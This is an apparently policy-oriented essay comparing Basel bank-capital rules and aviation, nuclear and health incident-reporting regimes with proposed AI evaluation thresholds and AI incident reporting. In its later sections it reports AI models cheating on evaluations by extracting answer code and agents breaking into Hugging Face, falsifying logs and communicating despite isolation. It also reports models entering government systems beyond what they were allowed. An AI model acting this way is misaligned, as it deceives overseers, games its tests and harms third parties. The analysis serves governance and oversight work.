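Britain's outline for the G20 has no evaluation threshold. The closest precedent is the minimum that governments agreed on for bank capital. In July 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, set it at 8% for international banks. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which a bank does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank below the minimum had to raise more capital or take fewer risks.

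### How the 8% rule worked

The 8% applied to a bank's risk-adjusted assets. The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gave each type of asset one of five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight, added up the results and had to hold capital worth 8% of the total.

| $100 million lent to | Weight | Amount that counts | Capital needed |
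|---|---|---|---|
| **A company** | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| **Home buyers, against mortgages** | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| **A bank in an OECD country** | 20% | $20 million | $1.6 million |
| **The government of an OECD country** | Normally 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

A bank with all four loans therefore needed $13.6 million of capital. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves.

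Members disagreed about what could make up the other half. British supervisors regarded some long-term debt as comparable to equity, while Swiss banks had used hidden reserves since 1961, according to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (2024). The Committee allowed both, within limits. It also let banks count part of the gain on shares they had held for years, which mattered most in Japan. A bank that had paid $20 million for shares now worth $60 million could count 45% of the $40 million gain, or $18 million.

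Where members still disagreed, the Committee often left the choice to national supervisors. Supervisors could pick the weight for loans to their own local authorities, and choose between two ways of measuring the risk on contracts such as swaps. One member thought only core capital should count, and the Committee recorded its view in a footnote. All twelve countries thus accepted the 8% ratio without fully agreeing on how to calculate it.

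### How the members arrived at 8%

The Committee had been meeting for a decade when Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked the central bank governors in 1984 for a common minimum level of capital. He suggested 5% of assets, without risk weights, and the governors refused. The Committee then began comparing the capital of large international banks under several definitions. This was useful groundwork but produced no agreement.

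American regulators meanwhile proposed stricter rules at home. Lichtenstein (1988) explains in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* that American banks complained that foreign competitors would not have to follow these rules. This is the enforcement problem from the safeguards example. Every country wanted sound banks, but each also wanted its own banks to have the advantage of looser rules.

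The United States and Britain then negotiated separately. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced on 8 January that the two countries had agreed on a common measure after three months of talks. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) declared the aim of bringing other major banking centres into line. Japan joined later that year, and in December the whole Committee agreed on a common framework. Amrein concludes that the bilateral deal, which had bypassed the Committee, greatly accelerated the Committee's negotiations.

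The other members had good reason to hurry, since few large international banks could do without access to New York and London. But the United States and Britain also needed the other members. Lichtenstein notes that American agencies postponed their final decision on the joint proposal until more countries had joined. The episode resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, in which some parties go ahead while the committee keeps talking. Outside pressure probably explains why the members agreed in 1987, but they could hardly have done so within eleven months without the Committee's earlier work on definitions.

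The number was a compromise. Proposals in 1985 and 1987 had aimed for 10% and 9%, and Amrein cites an analysis showing that most banks already had between 7% and 10%. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, and American and British banks could reach them only by counting some of their debt as capital. The members chose a figure that most banks could reach and defined capital generously enough to help each country's banks. They also gave banks more than four years to comply, until the end of 1992, with an interim minimum of 7.25% at the end of 1990.

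### How banks and governments got round it

The average capital ratio at major banks in the member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a 1999 review for the Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues could not say how much of the rise was due to the rule, because investors were also demanding more capital. The largest increases came in countries that had started near or below 8%, which suggests that the rule had some effect. By 1999 about a hundred countries had adopted the rule, most of which had played no part in writing it.

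By then, however, the biggest banks had learned to exploit the broad weights. A bank might lend $100 million to very safe companies and $100 million to shaky ones. It expects to need $2 million to cover bad years on the safe loans and $14 million on the shaky ones. The rule requires $8 million for each group, which adds up to the $16 million the bank needs. If the bank sells the safe loans to investors, the rule requires only $8 million, although the remaining loans still need $14 million. The bank can then report an official ratio as healthy as before, even though it has become much more fragile.

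Banks sold loans on a large scale. In March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had around $200 billion of such sales outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jackson and colleagues point out that banks often had other reasons to sell.

The rule also set a cutoff at one year. A bank that promised to lend a company $100 million at any time in the next thirteen months needed $4 million of capital, but it needed none if the promise ran for 364 days. Credit lines of 364 days became a standard product.

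The Committee has since rewritten the measurements several times. In 2004 it let large banks use their own models to calculate risk weights. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it required more and better capital under the agreement known as Basel III. In 2017 it limited how far banks could lower their requirements by using their own models. The basic 8% requirement has not changed, although banks must now hold buffers on top of it.

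Governments depart from the standards too. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) describes the Committee's programme for finding national rules that don't match its own. That year the Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" and the United States "largely compliant", according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The bad grade embarrassed the EU but had no other consequences for it.

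The 2017 changes are still not fully in force. American agencies first proposed rules to implement them in July 2023 and proposed a new version on 19 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. The new version would cut the core capital required of the largest American banks by an estimated 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The EU and Britain have delayed parts of their own rules to see what Washington decides, Mondaq reports. Britain plans to start in January 2027 but to leave the part on banks' own models of trading risk until 2028, according to the consultancy KPMG. The United States, which pressed the other members of this standing forum to move faster in 1987, is now slowing them down by hesitating.

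### The five parts of an AI threshold

A threshold for AI has at least five parts, and a developer can dispute any that the negotiators leave vague. The table compares the 1988 rule with an imaginary rule on hacking.

| Part | Banks in 1988 | An imaginary AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability or risk** | Borrowers fail to repay | A model breaks into a company's network without human help |
| **Test** | Five weights, applied to the bank's accounts | Fifty tasks, with fixed tools and scoring |
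| **Effort to elicit performance** | No close equivalent | Five attempts at each task, with prompts tuned to the model |
| **Pass mark** | 8% | Success in 20% of tasks |
| **Duty** | Raise capital or reduce risk | Strengthen safeguards before release |

The third part is the least familiar, because a model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get a good performance out of it, whereas a mortgage has the same risk weight however hard a supervisor examines it. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The model is therefore far below a 20% threshold with one attempt but above it with five. An agreement that specifies the 20% but not the number of attempts leaves open whether this model crosses the threshold.

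Fixing every detail of an evaluation can also mislead, because a prompt that suits one developer's model may produce the worst results from another's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to standardise the scoring but not always the prompts. For a threshold, requiring equal effort on each model's prompts may be fairer than requiring identical prompts, though it is harder to check.

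Negotiators will probably have to agree on the pass mark, the tasks and the number of attempts together, as the Basel members did with the 8% minimum capital ratio and the definition of capital. Otherwise, a government that concedes on the pass mark can make up for it by arguing for harder tasks or fewer attempts.

### How honest evaluators can reach opposite results

Even with all five parts in place, chance can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. If a model solves 10 of the 50 tasks under the imaginary rule, with one attempt per task, its measured success rate is 20% and the duty applies. But 50 tasks are a small sample of all the break-ins the model might attempt. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 11% to 33% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. A second evaluator with 50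 similar tasks could easily see eight successes, report 16%, and tell the developer to go ahead.

If the model's true rate is exactly 20%, an evaluator finds ten or more successes about 56% of the time, and two independent evaluators reach opposite conclusions 49% of the time. At a true rate of 25%, they still disagree 27% of the time, and one evaluator in six would clear the model.

More tasks narrow the interval, to between 17% and 24% with 100 successes in 500 tasks. But good hacking tasks take experts a long time to write, and old tasks become useless once models have seen the answers in training. However many tasks there are, evaluators will still split roughly evenly over a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold.

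A rule therefore has to say who gets the benefit of the doubt, and with small tests this matters more than moving the pass mark by a few points:

- If the duty applies unless the evaluator can rule out a true rate of 20%, five successes in 50 are enough to trigger it.
- If the duty applies only once the evaluator has shown that the true rate is at least 20%, it takes sixteen.

A cautious government and a developer in a hurry could both accept "20%" and have these two rules in mind.

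### The problem of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's results

A much larger disagreement arose in June 2026, when METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

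The estimate depended on how the evaluators counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failures (METR's usual method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as successes** | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a treaty had set a threshold at 24 hours, the model would have been under it by the first method and over it by the other two. Each method can reasonably be defended. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is also a skill, and it may be the one a hacking threshold is meant to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

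METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy, citing other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a reasonable use of the evidence, but it is expert judgement rather than an instrument reading. A government that suspected the expert of bias would have little to check that judgement against.

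The terms of access make the suspicion worse. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also observed that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. Unlike the loans a bank supervisor examines, a model might behave differently under examination, so even a perfectly run test could understate what it can do.

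### What became of the Seoul commitments

Governments and developers both promised thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *AI risk thresholds*, a brief by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the ministers' statement. In it, the signatory governments recognised their role in identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe without appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

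Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, signed separate voluntary commitments. Each agreed to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep them below that point, and not develop or deploy the model if it could not. The companies were to publish their policies before the Paris summit.

About ten of the sixteen signatories had published a policy by the time the Paris summit opened in February 2025, though several did so only in the last week and xAI's was still a draft. Zhipu AI and the French developer Mistral, among others, had not published one. The deadline probably helped, since only a few of the companies had such a policy when they signed. But the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and most companies described theirs in words, without naming a test and a score.

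The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. CFG had urged governments to begin in Paris with interim thresholds expressed in words and turn these into numbers later, as regulators of radiation and food safety have done where data were scarce.

The summits' lack of a permanent staff made this outcome more likely. Nobody had the job of drafting proposals between May and February, and the French hosts were free to choose a different agenda and did. But a secretariat could not have prevented the change of government in Washington three weeks before the summit. The Basel Committee had a permanent home and had met for twelve years before the American and British deal pushed its members to agree.

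### The EU's number and the companies' own limits

The European Union, which can make law, came closest to a common threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and reduce the risks. The developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not that capable, and the Commission can change the figure without renegotiating the whole Act.

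An advantage of measuring computation is that two people calculating it separately would get nearly the same answer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. Developers can calculate this before training starts, without having to get a model to show what it can do.

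The EU's threshold counts the operations used to train a model, but capability can grow without more of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. Part of the gain came from letting the model work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. The EU's threshold is easy to apply because it ignores much of what determines the risk, a weakness the Basel weights also had.

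The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds thresholds based on what a model can do. Developers that sign its safety chapter have to define "risk tiers" for at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model can do. Developers also have to leave a safety margin for uncertain measurements, which partly settles whether an uncertain result counts for or against them. But each company sets its own tiers. Meta declined to sign, so even within one legal system the code didn't cover every major developer.

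How far apart companies can be is clear from their limits on AI that automates AI research, as these stood in mid-2025.

| Developer | The threshold is reached when a model can | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Fully automate the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company | Protects the model more strictly against theft and makes a written case that it has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
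| **Google DeepMind** | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Protects the model more strictly against theft |
| **OpenAI ("Critical")** | Do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

One junior researcher is a much lower bar than a whole team, so a model could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain below the other two. However, OpenAI also had a lower "High" level for a model that helped its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Each company also measured models against its own staff, and outsiders don't know how skilled those employees are. The duties attached to the thresholds differed so much that setting all three thresholds at the same level would not have produced a common rule.

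Companies can also rewrite their limits. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its policy tracks and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. But it released the model under its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold on weapons.

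Some revision is healthy, because the first versions were based on guesses about models that did not yet exist. OpenAI's clause about rivals is more worrying and more instructive. In it, OpenAI has in effect said publicly that a developer will accept the burden of a threshold only while its competitors do, much as American banks told their regulators in the 1980s.

### Which obstacles a forum can remove

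A standing forum could settle most of the technical disputes before anyone knows which model will be affected. Its members could agree on the version of the test, the number of attempts, how to treat cheating, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result is uncertain. They could also agree that a result close to the threshold leads to a larger test at a third institute, which would resolve cases where one laboratory measures 16% and another 20%. The network of AI institutes has experience with nearly all of this, but it has agreed only on methods, not on a threshold, and it still lacks a government willing to attach a duty to the result.

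A forum could also review countries' compliance, as the Basel Committee does, to show which had written a threshold into law and which had weakened it. Such reviews work best when someone acts on them, and investors put pressure on banks with low capital ratios. Insurers and large customers might put similar pressure on AI developers if they could compare models on one scale.

However, no procedure can settle how much danger governments should accept. Two countries may agree that a model succeeds at 20% of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether that justifies a three-month delay. The Basel members partly avoided this question by setting the capital requirement near the level their banks already held. The equivalent for AI would be a threshold just above the scores of today's best models, which nobody would have to act on immediately. But scores rise, so that threshold may delay the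 leading developer next year.

Raising the threshold also doesn't settle the dispute over who bears the burden. In the earlier example, the best models scored 70 in Country 1 and 55 in Country 2. Suppose both gain ten points a year and the threshold is 75. Country 1's developers reach it in six months and Country 2's in two years, and the eighteen-month gap would be the same at any higher threshold. A distant threshold does help if governments are unsure who will be ahead when it is reached, because each might benefit from the other's restraint, but it won't persuade a government that is confident of keeping its lead.

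In banking, Britain and the United States, which had the largest financial centres, broke the deadlock with a deal in 1987. They could take it to a committee to which both belonged and where experts had spent three years on the measurements. The corresponding pair in AI is the United States and China, and a deal between them on a threshold would put similar pressure on other countries. But the network of AI institutes can't serve the same purpose as the banking committee without China, so the two governments would have to do the technical work themselves or hand it to ISO/IEC.

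## Agreeing on incident reporting

Washington and Beijing have made more progress on incident reporting than on thresholds. They have agreed to set up a channel for warnings but have not yet said what should go through it. Governments had the same problem with air crashes, reactor accidents and outbreaks of disease, and in each field they now have rules on who must tell whom, about what and how soon.

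### How aviation, nuclear power and health do it

The rules for reporting incidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An accident, or an incident that nearly became one | A release that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | Two "yes" answers to four questions, or one case of certain diseases |
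| **Deadline** | "Minimum of delay" for the first notice; 12 months, if possible, for the final report | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| **Recipient** | The states that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft, and ICAO | States that the release may affect, and the IAEA | WHO |
| **Protection for the reporter** | Investigators don't assign blame, and their records have legal protection | A state may give information in confidence | WHO advises against needless travel and trade restrictions |
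| **Record** | Many final reports late or missing | No state admitted to a release in 2017 | Slow and incomplete in early 2020 |

Suppose a French-built airliner, registered in Ireland and flown by an Indian airline, crashes in Kenya. Kenya must notify the other three countries and ICAO, then investigate. France, Ireland and India may each send a representative, so the manufacturer soon hears of any defect that its other aircraft might share.

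ICAO's Council first adopted Annex 13 in 1951. Its central rule is that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame or liability separately, but cockpit recordings and witness interviews stay out of other proceedings unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. Without this protection, pilots and mechanics would have good reason to say as little as possible.

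The United States has a separate scheme for near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots. The aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting scheme, and in 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty.

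Airliner crashes are hard to hide, so the weak point in aviation reporting is the final investigation report. In 2023, the airline association IATA found that only 96 of 214 accident investigations in the previous five years met the Chicago Convention's requirements.

A nuclear release is easier to deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The Early Notification Convention doesn't define how much radiation makes a release significant for another country. The levels over most of Europe were harmless, so a government could also have argued that the convention required no notice.

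The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, partly fills this gap. It has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and it covers failures of safety equipment even if no radioactive material escapes. The IAEA asks governments to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. Reporting is voluntary, and each government rates its own events. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5, and raised it to the maximum of 7 only after a month. Officials may therefore need to send a notice long before they know how serious an event is.

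The health regulations handle that uncertainty better. A government must notify WHO if it judges that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread to other countries, or it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to send the notice. WHO can also ask the government to explain news reports and other unofficial accounts, so staying silent may not keep an outbreak secret.

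WHO learned of Covid-19 from a notice about pneumonia cases that its staff found on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received details on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for at least a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease spread between people.

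The recipients were also slow to act. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and an independent panel concluded in 2021 that it could have done so by 22 January. The panel also found that many governments wasted February. A faster report from China would have helped, but perhaps less than it should have.

The regulations also failed to protect countries that reported promptly. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, against WHO's advice. Any government that finds the next variant will know that reporting it could bring similar restrictions.

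### Why the nuclear treaty took only five months

Governments adopted the nuclear convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. They did so inside the IAEA, which was 29 years old, so the case looks like strong evidence that standing forums help.

But the IAEA also existed in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its members discussed how to notify each other of such events but settled for voluntary guidelines, which came out in January 1985, nearly six years after the accident.

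The Chernobyl accident changed governments' positions on reporting nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing in public for nearly three days, until after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. By 14 May 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for an international early-warning system, so the government with the most reason to resist a reporting duty now supported one.

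The agency helped by speeding up the drafting. On 21 May its board asked for a text, and government experts wrote one in four weeks that summer, starting from the 1985 guidelines.

Without such a text, agreement can take much longer, as it did after a chemical accident later that year. In November 1986 a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine. European governments negotiated through an existing UN body, the Economic Commission for Europe, but adopted a convention on industrial accidents only in March 1992. Their convention also covers accident prevention and preparedness, so the comparison is not quite fair, but they took more than five years to adopt it, compared with five months after Chernobyl.

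The health regulations followed much the same course as the nuclear convention. WHO's members decided in 1995 to revise them but made little progress until the SARS epidemic of 2003, after which they finished the revision in two years.

In these cases, it seems to have taken a disaster for governments to accept a binding duty, while the standing body and its earlier drafts mostly affected how long the work took. This is a reason to draft AI incident reporting rules before governments are willing to make them binding.

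Agreeing on the nuclear convention quickly also meant accepting weaker terms. The convention is vague about which accidents countries must report, has no penalties, and makes reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. It took effect within a month partly because only three countries had to accept it first.

### AI reporting rules in force or due

The OECD has produced the nearest AI equivalent of the 1985 guidelines. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The OECD's voluntary common reporting framework of February 2025 turns these definitions into a form with 29 items, seven of which users must complete.

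Five other texts direct developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice adds deadlines. California and New York require reports under their laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. The White House issued its own demand for reports in October 2026.

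| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD framework** | Actual harm; hazards are a separate category | None | Whoever adopts the form | Voluntary |
| **EU code of practice** | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary code that supports a binding duty |
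| **California, SB 53** | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | A list close to California's, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | A new state office | In force from January 2027 |
| **White House statement** | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Not specified in general | Announced on 9 October 2026 |

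The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. A developer that signed the EU code has five days to report a serious breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if nobody has yet been harmed. California's law lists stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, criticise triggers of this kind. The developer is usually first to see a theft but is unlikely to see what the thieves do later. If the rule requires confirmed harm, the report comes too late for other countries to act on it. They also point out that some harms, such as large-scale manipulation, become visible only across many events, each too small to report. And a developer under time pressure can hardly decide whether an event has infringed laws that protect fundamental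 rights, which is one of the AI Act's tests.

One proposal sets out eight criteria for deciding whether to take an incident to other governments. Officials would first check that AI was a cause and that the incident isn't out of scope, as military uses are. They would then immediately escalate three kinds of incident: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. For anything else, they would consider whether it is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containing it takes cross-border coordination, whether irreversible harm reaches other countries, and whether a near miss exposes a weakness that other developers share. These criteria are much more specific than the nuclear convention's trigger, but harder to negotiate, since governments could object to each one separately.

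Experts do not agree on the definition of an AI incident either. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a closed meeting of 36 people from governments, AI companies, research and civil society, held in London in December 2025. Some definitions they discussed covered only proven damage, while others included near misses. Some left out deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with deepfakes. Participants also raised the question of whether widespread job losses from automation could count as an incident.

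The White House avoided these questions by issuing a statement that defined nothing. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the statement followed a report from the developer Anthropic that one of its models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

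Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later. California gives developers 15 days to report, though its law probably didn't apply, because the visa applications and the false tip are not known to have injured anyone. Yet the White House task force warned in its statement that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A developer could therefore comply with the one state law in force and still anger the federal government. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish companies that ignored it.

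A legally binding federal reporting deadline can take years to establish. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The responsible agency published a draft rule in April 2024. Companies complained about its scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties, and the final version was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Even when the rule takes effect, the organisation that was attacked will have to report, and it may not know that an AI model was responsible.

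### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025. The talks depended on the two leaders' interest, and no organisation with its own schedule of meetings existed to bring the officials back.

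When the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, they also scheduled their next exchange for November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". But President Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

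Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as well as the exchange of testing practices. China's public summary did not mention testing or human control as specific subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

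Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the understanding of November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

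Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), this was a change for a president who had resisted regulation, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions agreed terms for the incident channel.

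The two leaders are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. New technologies are among the summit's main subjects, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to come up there too, which would leave less time for the incident channel.

At the end of November, the public terms of the channel still lacked answers to at least five questions:

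- Which incidents require a notice?
- How soon must a government send it?
- What must the notice contain?
- Who staffs each end?
- What must the recipient do, and what may it not do, with the information?

Paul Triolo suggested that technical staff from existing AI safety institutions could run the channel, VOA reported. Melanie Sisson thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible if the channel has a routine level for engineers and an urgent one for heads of government.

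The missing trigger may be less damaging than it looks. The 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline didn't have one either. Its founding memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment, and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The two governments did not agree until 1971 on a class of events that required immediate notice, including unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation. But the hotline at least had working machines and people to read the messages.

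A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty to acknowledge a notice within a few hours would be a modest addition to the AI channel, and neither government would have to reveal any secrets to meet it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face under the older rules

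The best-documented incident of 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into its systems. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents appeared to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

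Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Whether either company would have had to alert another government depends greatly on which of the older reporting triggers one applies.

Under Annex 13, the break-in would need an investigation, as an accident if a compromised server counts as damage and otherwise as a serious incident, because it came close to being an accident. But the developer, the operator of the agents and the victim were all American. If an American aircraft with an American operator crashed in the United States, the United States would notify only ICAO, and other governments would have to wait for the published findings. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days. OpenAI and METR published theirs on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

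Under the **nuclear convention**, the United States would have had to warn other countries only if harm had crossed a border or might do so. That duty would have applied if the agents could have altered models that people download in those countries, but not if they had only read files on American servers. Nobody was likely to know which was true on the first day. INES would have been easier to apply, because it rates failures of safety barriers even if nothing gets out. The failure to isolate 1,200 agents might well have reached level 2, at which the IAEA asks for a report within 24 hours.

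The health regulations would most clearly have required a notice. An attack by hundreds of AI agents is unusual, and an intrusion into a platform with users in many countries could spread. The answer to two of the regulations' questions is therefore yes, which is enough to require a notice however serious the damage was. If the government had started its assessment when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it would have had until 19 July to notify.

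That is one day before OpenAI identified its agents. The health regulations allow for this because they cover events of unknown cause. Most of the AI rules, like Gomez and Machado's criteria, start instead with whether an AI model was involved. Requiring proof of this first might have delayed the warning until 20 July or later. It would be safer to require a first notice when AI involvement is plausible and let the sender correct it afterwards.

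The newer AI rules are no easier to apply. Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, if the code covered an internal test in the United States. California's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than escape, so lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report.

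The breach of Australia's health data portal is a simpler case. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The effect plainly crossed a border, since an American company's model had entered a foreign government's system, but it was probably too minor to count as significant under anything like the nuclear convention.

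### The scientists' registry and the case against it

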